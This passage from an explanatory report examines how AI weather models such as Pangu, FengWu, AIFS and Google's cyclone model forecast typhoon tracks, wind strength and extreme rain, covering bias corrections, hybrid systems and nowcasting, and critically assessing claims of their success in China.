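| Track, 72 hours ahead | 120 to 230 km | 120 to 165 km |
| Track, 120 hours ahead | 350 to 700 km | 340 to 550 km |
| Wind speed, 24 hours ahead | 4 to 6 m/s | 10 to 12 m/s |

The best physical model was as good as the best AI model at three days and almost as good at five, but the worst AI model was much better than the worst physical model. A weather service that already has the best physical forecasts would therefore gain little by switching to an AI model, while one with a mediocre model could gain a great deal. Some of the gap between the worst models may arise because the eight physical models would tend to cover a wider range than the six AI models.

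The AI models' track errors differed more beyond 48 hours, so the choice of AI model matters most for longer forecasts. The five-day figures depend heavily on one storm, Super Typhoon Halong, which the forecasts placed much too far west. For example, if 20 five-day forecasts had an average error of 300 km, adding five forecasts of one badly predicted storm, each with an error of 1,500 km, would raise the average to 540 km.

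The ranges for wind do not overlap. Yang and colleagues found that the AI models underestimated typhoon strength at every lead time, though by less than in 2024. Dolphin had winds of 42 m/s when it made landfall. A forecast 11 m/s too low would have put it in the severe tropical storm class, two below its actual class on China's scale.

Part of any error in a wind forecast comes from the difficulty of measuring a typhoon at sea. The CMA's AI program for estimating a storm's current strength from satellite images had an average error of 3.9 m/s in a test on 2020 data. An error of 4 to 6 m/s in a next-day forecast is therefore not much larger.

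China's official typhoon track forecasts in 2025 had an average error of 58 km at 24 hours, 5 km less than in 2016–2020, according to People's Daily. Forecasters produce the official track after comparing many models, so this figure measures the whole forecasting system, not the AI models alone. Dolphin took three to four hours to travel 58 km as it approached the coast.

### Which way the models err

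For its test of the 2024 season, the Typhoon Committee received 19 sets of AI forecasts from weather services in China, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea. Many sets came from the same few models started from different analyses. South Korea, for example, supplied nine sets by running Pangu, GraphCast and FourCastNet from three analyses each.

FengWu and FuXi had consistently small track errors in both Hong Kong's and Shanghai's runs. GraphCast did too when South Korea started it from the European analysis. Biases in direction depended on both the model and the analysis it started from. Pangu put storms too far left one to two days ahead when it started from the Japanese or British analysis, while GraphCast and FourCastNet, started from the European one, tended to put them too far right at somewhat longer lead times. At five days, every model moved storms too fast. Here too, a single storm,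 Typhoon Shanshan, strongly influenced the long-range errors.

All 17 forecast sets with enough wind data underestimated storm strength. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had the smallest bias. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* similarly reports that AIFS had smaller position errors than ECMWF's physical model but generally larger errors in strength.

The committee's experts then compared AI models with official forecasts and two physical models. The AI models had the smallest track errors, by a margin that grew with lead time. However, the experts had picked the best AI model from each contributing weather service using results from the same season, whereas the official group included all five agencies. This makes the AI models look better than they would to a forecaster, who must choose a model before the season starts. Even so, the AI models did worse on wind, with a bias often more than twice that of the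 official and physical forecasts.

Rankings for wind are also less certain than they look, because best tracks are partly estimates. NTT's *Assessing AI weather models' tropical cyclone intensity forecasts* (2026) tests whether this affects the order of the models by comparing forecasts of a 2024 typhoon with direct measurements from unmanned surface craft near Okinawa.

### Sudden turns

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), from a research institute in Guangzhou, examined Pangu's forecasts for 2020–2024. Pangu predicted tracks better than the physical models overall but did worse on the rare sudden turns that forecasters find hardest, such as Khanun's in 2023.

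Researchers at Japan's weather service got a more favourable result. They ran Pangu from the agency's own analysis for every typhoon of 2021–2023 and found that it stayed accurate for storms with unusual tracks. It did not help with "forecast busts", when many physical models make large errors together, possibly because the models share a flawed analysis. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because an unusual track does not necessarily involve a sudden turn.

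AI models predicted Typhoon Danas's turn towards Taiwan in July 2025 before physical models did. On 30 June, before the storm had formed, the AI models correctly predicted that it would enter the South China Sea, but on a track towards western Guangdong. A day later, most of them predicted the right-angle turn. The physical models still showed the storm crossing the western North Pacific, and agreed with the AI models only on 2 and 3 July. The Typhoon Committee reasonably presents Danas as an example of the AI models' value at long lead times, but Khanun would have supported the opposite conclusion.

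### Why AI models do well on tracks

Large-scale winds steer typhoons, and AI models have plenty of data from which to learn these winds. Every atmospheric state in the training data includes the subtropical high and other large pressure systems, whether or not there is a typhoon. Smoothing also does little harm to track forecasts, because averaging the pressure over squares 50 km wide makes a round storm shallower but leaves its lowest point in nearly the same place.

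*Comparison of AI and NWP models* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Pangu's better typhoon tracks could come partly from a better analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's state from which a forecast starts. The Japanese results weaken this explanation, because Pangu's tracks remained accurate when it started from Japan's analysis. The analysis and the model could both contribute, since a better analysis helps any model and a neural network can still use the same analysis more effectively than a physical model does.

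### Why the winds are too weak

A typhoon's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. Grid points 28 km apart may all miss the ring or catch only its edge. ERA5, the training data, has a slightly coarser grid, so its storms are already too weak, and a network that reproduced it perfectly would still underestimate a strong typhoon. Training the network to minimize average error smooths the storm further as lead time grows.

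A better starting state does not solve the problem of errors in forecasting typhoon strength. Shi and colleagues found that Pangu's strength forecasts changed little when they started the model from different analyses of the atmosphere.

The models' winds are too weak even for their own central pressures. In real typhoons the two go closely together, and a widely used formula, which the meteorologists Atkinson and Holliday fitted to storms in the western Pacific, is roughly

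V = 3.45 × (1010 − p)^0.644

where V is the highest sustained wind in m/s and p the central pressure in hectopascals. A storm with a pressure of 950 should have winds of about 48 m/s, and one with a pressure of 960 about 43. An error of 10 hectopascals therefore explains a wind error of only about 5 m/s. But AIFS's pressures in 2025 were on average 10 hectopascals too high and its winds 15 m/s too weak, by the figures that Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, give for storms worldwide. Most of the wind error must have another cause, probably the coarse grid, which blurs a narrow ring of wind more than it blurs the broader dip in pressure.

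This mismatch also allows a simple correction to the wind forecasts. Google researchers calculated wind from the pressures forecast by the company's GenCast model, using a formula they had adjusted to suit those pressures. This significantly reduced GenCast's wind errors.

#### Storms missing from the training data

Very strong typhoons are rare, so a network's training data include few of them. The extreme case is a gray swan, which *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines as an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the historical record.

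In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how removing strong storms from the training data affects an AI model's forecasts. They trained several versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another left out every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above on the American five-step scale. Two more left out such storms from one region each, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They tested all the versions on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

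All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. But the version trained without any strong storms could not forecast a category 5 storm, because it had not learned to generalize from weak storms to stronger ones. The versions trained without strong storms from a single ocean showed some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms in the other oceans.

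This is partly reassuring for China, because a typhoon stronger than any on record near Zhejiang may still resemble one in the training data from near the Philippines or Florida. But the network could fail on a typhoon stronger than any in the data, and the normal scores would not reveal this weakness, since the version trained without strong storms passed the test on everyday weather.

### Correcting the wind afterwards

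If a model's errors in strength are regular, a second program can learn to correct them. Allen and colleagues did this for AIFS. Their correction takes the winds, temperatures and other fields around the forecast storm and estimates how far AIFS's wind is from the truth. It blends two methods, a set of decision trees and a set of small neural networks:

corrected wind = AIFS wind + 0.6 × (trees' correction) + 0.4 × (networks' correction)

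If AIFS predicts 25 m/s, the trees' correction is +20 m/s and the networks' is +15 m/s, the final forecast is 25 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 15) = 43 m/s. The researchers trained the system on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 70 storms in 2025. The average wind error over lead times from 12 hours to seven days fell from 14.9 to 5.6 m/s overall, and from 11.5 to 5.0 m/s in the western Pacific.

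The language model Claude Fable 5 designed, trained and tested the correction in a few hours, following a few instructions from one scientist, and the human researchers then checked the results. A weather service would therefore not need a large team to build something similar.

The CMA already uses its own correction for the AI models it runs. A neural network uses data on the air around the typhoon to adjust the forecast wind and remove the average underestimate. The Typhoon Committee says this cuts the average error by 40%. A cut of that size would reduce an error of 11 m/s to 6.6 m/s, slightly worse than the physical models' range for 2025. The AI models in the Shanghai institute's comparison presumably had no such correction, given how weak their forecast storms were.

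Wang and Chen (2026), in *TC-Next*, combine GraphCast's forecast with infrared satellite images of the storm to predict its position and strength 6 to 24 hours ahead. Their program's errors in strength were between a sixth and a third of an ordinary tracker's. They trained it only on GraphCast forecasts for the western Pacific, but it also beat the ordinary tracker on Pangu's forecasts without retraining. Pangu's forecasts must therefore contain useful signs of a storm's strength, even though their winds are too weak.

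Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (about 15 m/s) within 24 hours, is still the hardest case to forecast. AIFS missed these events entirely, with an average error of 37 m/s. The correction reduced the error to 11 m/s, about the same as in the official American forecasts, but both the corrected and American forecasts still underestimated these storms' winds by about 10 m/s on average. These figures cover only the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, where the American forecasts are available for comparison.

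The CMA has a program that uses satellite images to predict whether a typhoon will intensify rapidly in the next 12 hours, with an accuracy above 75%. If that figure is simply the share of correct predictions, it is a weak result. If one case in ten involved rapid intensification, a program that always predicted "no" would be right 90% of the time.

### Google's cyclone model

Google trained its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on storm records as well as weather maps. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature*. Its grid spacing is about 28 km, the same as Pangu's. The training data included about 20 terabytes of weather data but only about 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 storms, or one two-millionth as much.

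The records are tables, but the network works with maps, so the team had to turn one into the other. For each storm they drew a map with the value

E = exp(−d² / (2 × 120²))

where d is the distance from the storm's centre in kilometres. The value is 1 at the centre and falls to 0.61 at 120 km. On further maps they wrote the storm's recorded wind, pressure and size into every grid cell within 120 km of the centre and left the rest blank. A storm with winds of 70 m/s therefore has the number 70 on its map, even if no wind on the ordinary weather map is above 40. The network learns to predict all these maps along with the weather. During a forecast, a tracker finds the storm from the first kind of map and reads its strength from the others.

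The model produces ensembles, usually of 50 members, and the team trained it to minimise the CRPS, a score that does not reward blurred forecasts. They trained it only on years before 2023 and tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. Five days ahead, the ensemble's average position was wrong by 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble and 335 km for GenCast. These figures are not comparable with the Shanghai institute's results for 2025 because they cover storms worldwide in other years.

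For strength, Alet and colleagues mainly compared Google's model with HAFS, a detailed American model built for hurricanes. Google's model had smaller wind errors at every lead time, with a difference of 3.75 knots (about 2 m/s) at three days. The difference was statistically significant from half a day to three and a quarter days. However, the comparison with HAFS covered only the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, so it does not test Google's model against a specialised typhoon model near China. The team also acknowledge that Google's model has an advantage because its figure is an ensemble average, while HAFS makes a single forecast.

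It also did well at forecasting rapid intensification in the same two oceans. Its threat score, which weighs hits against misses and false alarms, was 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models.

The team tested each part of the method separately. Training on storm records slightly improved tracks from about the fifth day on, but it hardly changed the forecast strength when an ordinary tracker read it from the weather maps. Alet and colleagues show in their supplement that the large improvement in strength forecasts came from reading the new maps instead. The network had learned to recognise how strong the real storm would be from a blurred storm and its surroundings, although the storms in the simulated atmosphere were no stronger.

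*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates the winds on forecast maps from GenCast and a network of the type that Google's cyclone model uses, after extra training on operational analyses. Both placed storms more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did, but their winds were still too weak. Training for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is evidently not enough by itself to make the winds strong enough.

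No one can yet fully explain how such a coarse model forecasts strength so well. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open research question and reports that even a small version with a 111 km grid performs well. A physical model needs a fine grid because it has to calculate the winds around the eye. A network can instead learn which large-scale conditions tend to come with strong storms. This should work for storms that resemble those in the records, but the gray swan experiment suggests that it could fail for storms unlike them.

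Physical models can still improve forecasts when combined with AI models. When Alet and colleagues combined their model with the averages of several models that American forecasters use, errors fell by an average of 28% for track and 6% for wind. For strength at long lead times, the conventional average was more accurate than Google's model alone. Japan's weather service also found that mixing AI and physical models gave better typhoon tracks than mixing AI models only. Different kinds of model make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when the forecasts are combined.

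Google has since released a successor that also takes in satellite images and starts a new forecast every hour. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report that it forecasts cyclones better than its predecessor.

### Hybrids in Shanghai and Hong Kong

China's weather services have mostly taken another route, in which an AI model predicts the large-scale weather and a detailed physical model computes the storm. The Shanghai Typhoon Institute's hybrid joins FuXi to the institute's own regional model, SHTM. One common way to connect two such models is nudging, which adds a term to the physical model's equations:

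rate of change = physics + (AI value − model value) / τ

The time τ sets how strongly the extra term pulls the regional physical model toward FuXi. If FuXi has a wind of 12 m/s, the regional model has 9 m/s and τ is six hours, the term adds 0.5 m/s each hour. Developers usually apply the term only to large weather patterns, so that the AI model guides the winds that steer the typhoon while the regional model simulates the eye and rainbands.

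*Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (Niu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hybrid's surface winds were better than those of either parent model in both strength and pattern, and that its clouds were more realistic than SHTM's. Refining the grid from 9 km to 3 km improved wind strength further but needs about 27 times as much computing.

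The Hong Kong Observatory has a similar hybrid system. In case studies, it captured the rapid intensification of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024 with only small short-term errors. Hong Kong's forecasters now consult it alongside other models.

Niu's finding that a finer grid helps seems to conflict with Google's result, but the hybrid has to simulate the ring of strong wind, while Google's network estimates a single number for it. The hybrid's method is slower but has an important advantage for flood forecasting, because it gives a consistent picture of wind, cloud and rain at every point. Google's storm maps give the storm's wind, pressure and size but not its rain.

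Another option is to give the AI model itself a finer grid. When Japanese researchers increased a network's resolution around Japan, it could reproduce very strong typhoons. *DaYu-TC* (2026) describes a regional network for the western Pacific with a grid of about 11 km. Its developers first trained it on ordinary weather, then changed the loss to put more weight on strong winds and low pressures. Their test set has only 16 storms, all from 2023, so it can include few of the most violent typhoons.

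### Bavi and Dolphin

Two storms in the summer of 2026 gave AI models a reputation for beating conventional forecasts. Before Bavi reached Zhejiang in July, the AI and physical models predicted different paths for it. The AI-predicted tracks then shifted west, and the storm took the path that people have since credited AI with predicting.

The AI forecasts of Bavi's track shifted, so either the earlier or the later ones must have been further from its final path. Any assessment of their accuracy therefore depends on which day's forecasts are used. The CMA's forecasters look at four Chinese AI models (Fengqing, Pangu, FengWu and FuXi), but also at GraphCast and FourCastNet from the United States and AIFS from Europe, so an accurate AI forecast may not have come from a Chinese model.

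One storm is very little evidence. If the two groups of models are equally good overall, the AI group will be closer about half the time when they disagree. If the AI group were closer in five such storms in a row, that would be much more persuasive, because it would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

FengWu, a single Chinese model, reportedly forecast Dolphin's landfall five days ahead to within 30 km and 30 minutes, while the official forecasts for the storm shifted repeatedly. Dolphin moved at most 10 km in half an hour, so the total error would have been no more than about 32 km. That would make this five-day forecast more accurate than China's average official forecast for one day ahead.

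If five-day errors follow a bell curve in every direction and average 340 km, the best figure for any AI model in 2025, a given forecast has about a 0.7% chance of an error of 32 km or less. But the developers of other models could also have announced a success like FengWu's. Seven AI models that each run twice a day produce 14 forecasts, and if their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would be this close is about 9%. The errors are not independent, which lowers that figure, but the summer had several typhoons, which raises it. Dolphin may also have been easier than average to forecast, because the subtropical high stayed strong all the way across the Pacific.

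The comparison with the official forecasts is uneven too. Those forecasts were public as they came out, including the ones that proved wrong, but the developers reported one FengWu forecast after the storm had landed. If FengWu ran twice a day, it made about ten forecasts in those five days, and they may have shifted as well. The claim also covers only the place and time of landfall. The developers reported nothing about how FengWu forecast the wind, which is its usual weakness.

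Results for a whole season would be much better evidence. Yang and colleagues published results for the 2025 season in spring 2026, so comparable figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027. FengWu's developers could settle the question about Dolphin sooner by releasing every forecast the model made for the storm, each with its start time.

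## Forecasting heavy rain, from days to hours ahead

A forecast can get a typhoon's track right and still put the heaviest rain in the wrong valley. During Dolphin, the wettest station in Zhejiang recorded more than four times the regional average rainfall. Mountains cause much of this difference by forcing moist air upwards, and clusters of thunderstorms only a few kilometres across add to it.

Global AI models cannot show such contrasts on a grid with points 28 km apart. At Zhejiang's latitude, each value represents nearly 700 square kilometres. If 200 mm of rain falls on a tenth of that area and 20 mm on the rest, a perfect forecast for the grid cell would be the average, 38 mm, which is less than a fifth of what falls on the wettest part.

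### 50 mm in two valleys

Training the models to minimize squared error weakens the rain they predict even further. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 100 mm on valley A or on valley B. As with the typhoon that could be in either of two places, the model will predict the average, 50 mm in both valleys, because this has half the expected squared error of picking one. A flood forecaster may then conclude that neither valley will flood, even though one of them will get 100 mm.

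FuXi's developers used absolute error, which favours the median and can be even worse for rain. If a place has a 40% chance of 100 mm and a 60% chance of none, the median is zero, so the forecast is zero. *TaiJi* (2026), a paper on combining AI and physical forecasts, makes this point about rain in general, since most six-hour totals are zero or small and a few are very large.

Ordinary scores also favour weak forecasts, because of what Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, describe as the "double penalty". A forecast that puts a storm of the right size in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the predicted rain did not fall and once where the real rain did, while a forecast with no storm is penalised only once.

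*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather models, gives a formula for the cost of misplacing a weather pattern:

mean squared error = A² × [1 − cos(ℓd / R)]

Here A is the strength of the pattern, ℓ the number of its waves that would fit around the globe, d the distance by which the forecast misplaces it and R the Earth's radius. For a cluster of thunderstorms, ℓ is about 200, and misplacing it by 50 km adds roughly A² to the error. For a pattern as large as the subtropical high, with ℓ around 5, the same displacement adds less than a thousandth of A². Leaving either pattern out altogether adds A²/2. A model can therefore halve its error by omitting the thunderstorms instead of misplacing them by 50 km, while for the large pattern a definite forecast gives the smaller error. This largely explains why AI models can forecast tracks well but heavy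 rain poorly.

### Putting the heavy rain back

Developers can change what they reward. The team behind TaiJi first trained their network on absolute error, then tuned it with a loss that includes the term

(B − 1)²

where B is the number of heavy-rain forecasts divided by the number of heavy-rain events. If the network predicts heavy rain at 4 points and it falls at 10, B is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.36. In an example from the South Pacific, the tuned network matched the position and strength of the heaviest rain better than the models it combines, most of which made the rain too weak and too spread out. The term by itself would be satisfied by the right number of storms in the wrong places, so it has to work alongside a measure of position.

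A Chinese team used a different method in *Enhancing the Forecasting Capability of Multi-Model Blending Algorithms for Extreme Precipitation* (2026). Their network blends the rain forecasts of several models, but it predicts how likely each intensity of rain is at each place instead of predicting an amount directly, which avoids much of the blurring. They trained it on readings from 2,411 national weather stations as well as on gridded data. Numerical models sometimes put a whole rain belt one or two degrees of latitude (110 to 220 km) too far north or south, and a program that only adjusts the amount at each point can't correct that error.

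Smoothing also makes models forecast rain where there should be none. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) tested a version of FuXi that forecast too much drizzle and scored worse than the European high-resolution forecast on daily rain. When the researchers made the network conserve mass and energy, most of the excess drizzle disappeared and the overall rain score improved. Its forecasts of extreme rain were about as realistic as before.

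*GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast's forecasts with satellite estimates of rain for the 2021–2024 monsoon seasons. Over the central monsoon region, GraphCast underestimated rainfall by only about 1 mm a day and followed the day-to-day changes closely. But along the Western Ghats, a steep range near the west coast, its forecasts of peak rainfall were 15 to 20% too low one day ahead and 25 to 30% too low three days ahead. Zhejiang and Fujian also have mountains close to a warm sea, so GraphCast may well have a similar bias there.

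Even the size of such a bias is hard to establish. An earlier version of the same study found that GraphCast forecast far too much rain, because an error in processing the satellite data had roughly halved the observed amounts. Rain gauges can be inaccurate too. *MAUSAM* (2025) checked three AI models against Indian gauges in 2024. It found that day-ahead forecasts agreed well with the gauges on national totals but had too much rain in some regions, and it suggests that the gauges may have caught too little.

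Chinese forecasters now use AI to forecast extreme rain several days ahead. Zhang Fanghua, chief forecaster at the National Meteorological Center, said in October 2026 that her team had reviewed decades of extreme rainfall case by case and trained an AI program on those cases and on forecasters' experience. According to Science and Technology Daily's *巧用AI“追风测雨”* (2026), the program can now forecast extreme rain three days ahead, but the article gives no accuracy scores. Because errors in a thunderstorm grow quickly, a three-day forecast can at best identify the region and the day, not the town where 50 mm will fall in an hour.

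### Weather beyond the record

Deadly rain is often heavier than any in the local record, and therefore heavier than any in an AI model's training data for that place. The largest test of AI models on record-breaking weather covers heat, cold and wind, but not rain. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu and FuXi with the European high-resolution forecast. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond everything in ERA5 for that grid point and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. On land in 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these were not dangerous, since a heat record for January can still be mild.

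The AI models mostly had smaller errors than the European model across all the weather of 2020, but the European model forecast record-breaking weather better at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too weak, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compare this to a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The result fits the experiment in which a network trained without strong typhoons could not forecast one.

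Other researchers object to choosing test cases by their outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for each of 100 days is 38°C, and half the days turn out at 36°C and half at 40°C. Anyone who looks only at the 40°C days will find even this forecast 2 degrees too low. The wider the range of outcomes, the larger the apparent error on the most extreme days. A model that predicts the average will therefore seem unable to forecast values above a certain level, whether or not it can handle new extremes.

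Zhang, Fischer and colleagues knew of this problem and ran further tests, including one that selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. The European model still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that the ranking depends heavily on the method. It compares the European model with Pangu, GraphCast and Aurora, another AI model, on the records of 2022, all started from the same analyses. The European model did best when the researchers looked only at records that occurred. When they counted all cases and scored how much information each forecast contained, it was best only at short lead times. It typically erred by predicting records that did not occur, while the AI models more often missed real ones.

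For evacuation decisions, a missed flood is usually worse than a false alarm, so officials who read the raw forecasts would have good reason to prefer the European model's bias.

#### Two tests on rain

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases and depends heavily on the size of the grid. But they mention one encouraging case, in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

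*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* also evaluated rain forecasts, using 24-hour totals from 2020. It converted each forecast into a range of probabilities, based on how much rain had tended to follow forecasts of that size at the same place and lead time. If a GraphCast forecast of 40 mm was often followed by 90 mm, the converted forecast would reflect this. After the conversion, GraphCast outperformed the European model on record rain at every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first days. Pangu was excluded because it does not forecast rain.

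This is good evidence that GraphCast's rain forecasts contain useful information about extremes, but a forecaster could not read that information directly from the forecast map. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same year they tested. In daily use, the conversion would give any new record a probability of zero, because it builds its ranges only from amounts already observed. They also checked the forecasts against ERA5 on a 1.5-degree grid. One grid cell covers about a quarter the area of Zhejiang, so a "record" in this test is a very wet day over a large region.

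Loveday and Hertneky used rain gauge measurements to compare GraphCast with HRRR, an American physical model with a 3 km grid, in 973 forecasts from 2022 to 2024. To avoid the double penalty, they treated all the forecast values in an area around each gauge as an ensemble. When the areas were about the same size for both models, HRRR was better at extreme rain only at short lead times. The forecasts covered just two days. The study's strictest threshold was for heavy rain, but far below record amounts. A place exceeds it in one six-hour period out of a thousand, or about one and a half times a year.

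The results for heat favour AI more when the models produce ensembles. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the European physical ensemble on the records of 2022. The AI ensembles were better for heat and cold at almost every lead time. For heat, their advantage grew as the records became more extreme, partly because the European ensemble predicted too many extreme records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for heat. For wind, the advantage shrank for more extreme records and at longer lead times.

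AI models' skill at forecasting extreme wind is probably a better guide to their skill with heavy rain than their skill with heat is. A heatwave covers a large region for days and depends on broad pressure patterns, which the models forecast well. The strongest winds and the heaviest rain both come from small features that the models' grid blurs, and rain is patchier than wind. AI ensembles can probably help forecasters see several days ahead which provinces are at risk, but their success with record heat is weak evidence of whether they would predict 600 mm of rain or 300 mm.

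### Carrying the radar picture forward

Over the next few hours, forecasters can work from rain that they already see. A weather radar sends out pulses of microwaves and measures how strongly raindrops reflect them. Nowcasting programs compare successive radar images to find out how the rain is moving, then carry it forward. The underlying equation is

∂x/∂t + v·∇x = s

where x is the rain rate, v the speed and direction of the rain pattern, and s its growth or decay. Over a short step it becomes

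rain here next = rain now at the place it will come from + growth

Suppose a belt of rain is moving east at 36 km/h. The rain that will reach a village in an hour is now 36 km to its west. If it is falling there at 30 mm an hour and strengthens by 2 mm an hour every ten minutes, it will be falling at 42 mm an hour when it reaches the village. A program that moves the rain without changing its intensity would predict 30 mm an hour.

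Established programs of this kind work well for about an hour. After that they put storms in the wrong place and lose the small ones, because a single thunderstorm may last only tens of minutes. Neural networks trained on radar images could learn how storms grow and decay, but the early ones blurred heavy rain for the reasons given above. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021), a study by DeepMind and Britain's Met Office, introduced a network that generates sharp images up to 90 minutes ahead. The storms it predicted still tended to fade too quickly in extreme rain.

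### NowcastNet, the network behind Fenglei

NowcastNet, which the CMA runs as Fenglei, forecasts three hours ahead in two stages (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023, *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*).

The first stage follows the equation above. A network uses about an hour and a half of radar images to predict the motion v and the growth s for each ten-minute step. The program then moves and adjusts the rain accordingly. The network's developers trained it on the error over the whole forecast, so it learns motion and growth together. This stage predicts only features of about 20 km or larger.

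A generative network then adds detail down to 1 or 2 km. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real radar images from generated ones, while the generative network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Blurred images are easy to recognise as generated, so this training discourages blurring. Like GenCast, the generative network takes random numbers as input, so a forecaster can run it several times to get an ensemble. Any one member may show realistic fine detail but place the rain in the wrong village.

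Two further choices favour heavy rain. In the loss, each point has the weight

w = min(24, 1 + x)

where x is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. An error where 20 mm an hour is falling therefore counts 21 times as much as one where it is dry. The developers also compared the heaviest rain within small blocks instead of point by point, so a storm that is a few kilometres out of place costs little.

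At the CMA's invitation, 62 senior forecasters from the national centre and 23 provincial centres judged the results. Each looked at 15 cases of extreme rain without knowing which model had made each forecast. The table gives the share of cases in which they ranked NowcastNet first among the competing methods, one of which the CMA was already using.

| | American cases | Chinese cases |
|---|---|---|
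| Forecasters knew what happened next | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| Forecasters did not know | 71.9% | 64.4% |

The second row is closer to real work, where a forecaster has to choose before the rain arrives. In one case from May 2021, three storms developed over eastern China. The other two neural networks lost all three storms within two hours. NowcastNet's positions for them were still plausible after three hours, although its line of thunderstorms was not quite right.

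The Chinese test cases cover only April to June 2021, so they leave out July, when the flood season peaks. The developers also cut off the American training data at 128 mm an hour, and rainfall in China sometimes comes close to that limit, at more than 100 mm in an hour. Public accounts of Fenglei give no scores from an actual flood season.

Regional weather services are also building nowcasting models. Tianjin's weather bureau, one of the first to try the CMA's plan for a new nowcasting system, had an AI model running in the 2026 flood season, according to Tianjin Daily. On 12 October the bureau released Zhixiang-Sinan, a model for the Haihe river basin, Xinhua reported. *A Technical Framework for Whole-Process Forecasting of Rainstorm-Induced Flash Floods* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 80% accuracy three hours ahead for its method of extrapolating radar echoes in Ningxia.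 The paper does not define accuracy, and in a region as dry as Ningxia a method can be right most of the time by predicting no rain.

### Four hours from satellite images

Radar detects a storm once it contains enough rain or ice to reflect radar pulses. Satellites can detect the growing cloud earlier, and they also cover the sea and remote mountains beyond radar range. In January 2026 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) presented a model that uses images from the Fengyun-4 satellites to predict thunderstorms and heavy rain up to four hours ahead. Existing forecasts reached 20 minutes to two hours ahead, according to The Star's *Hong Kong scientists launch AI model to better predict extreme weather* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *HKUST-developed AI model 'able to forecast storms 4 hrs ahead'* that the national and Hong Kong weather services were testing the model.

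It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by recent satellite images, until a sharp forecast image remains. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, says the model improved accuracy by more than 15% in tests, but doesn't say what it was compared with.

On 29 October the national satellite centre released two of its own AI models for Fengyun data. One takes two hours of Fengyun-4 images, predicts how the clouds will change over the next four hours and marks areas where severe storms may form. It separates the movement of large weather systems from the formation and decay of small ones, according to Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026). NowcastNet's first stage similarly separates motion from growth.

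The January and October models are probably closely related, so the two announcements should not count as independent successes. China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026) says that a study of the Fengyun model appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. HKUST says its own model is based on a *PNAS* paper on four-hour thunderstorm forecasts, and lists the satellite centre among its partners. An earlier version of that paper, *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using a deep diffusion model of satellite data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024), received funding from a Fengyun programme.

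A satellite mostly observes the tops of clouds. The Fengyun model can show that a violent storm is likely over a county, but a flood model requires an estimate of how many millimetres of rain will reach the ground. Forecasters will probably find the Fengyun model most useful as an early alert, and then turn to radar once the rain begins.

The other Fengyun model describes typhoons. Every 15 minutes, it takes 27 seconds to combine more than 20 satellite products into a report on the storm's position, structure, strength and rain. It shows the images behind each conclusion so that forecasters can check it. Han Bowei, an engineer at the centre, told China Daily that all the models' conclusions can be verified. Forecasters can verify a description of the current storm immediately, but they have to wait four hours to verify a four-hour forecast.

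### What 48 minutes means

In 2025, Chinese warnings of severe storms came an average of 48 minutes ahead, 10 minutes more than in 2016–2020 and the longest on record, according to People's Daily. This lead time is a much better measure of the whole system than the range of any one model. A model may forecast four hours ahead, but forecasters issue a warning only when they trust the forecast, which for small storms is often much later.

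The average warning time does not measure false alarms, which tend to increase when forecasters warn earlier. It also depends on how the CMA counts storms that it missed. If it warns of two storms 72 minutes ahead and misses a third, the average is 72 minutes if the missed storm is left out and 48 if it counts as zero. People's Daily does not explain which method the CMA uses, or how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from new radars and satellites.

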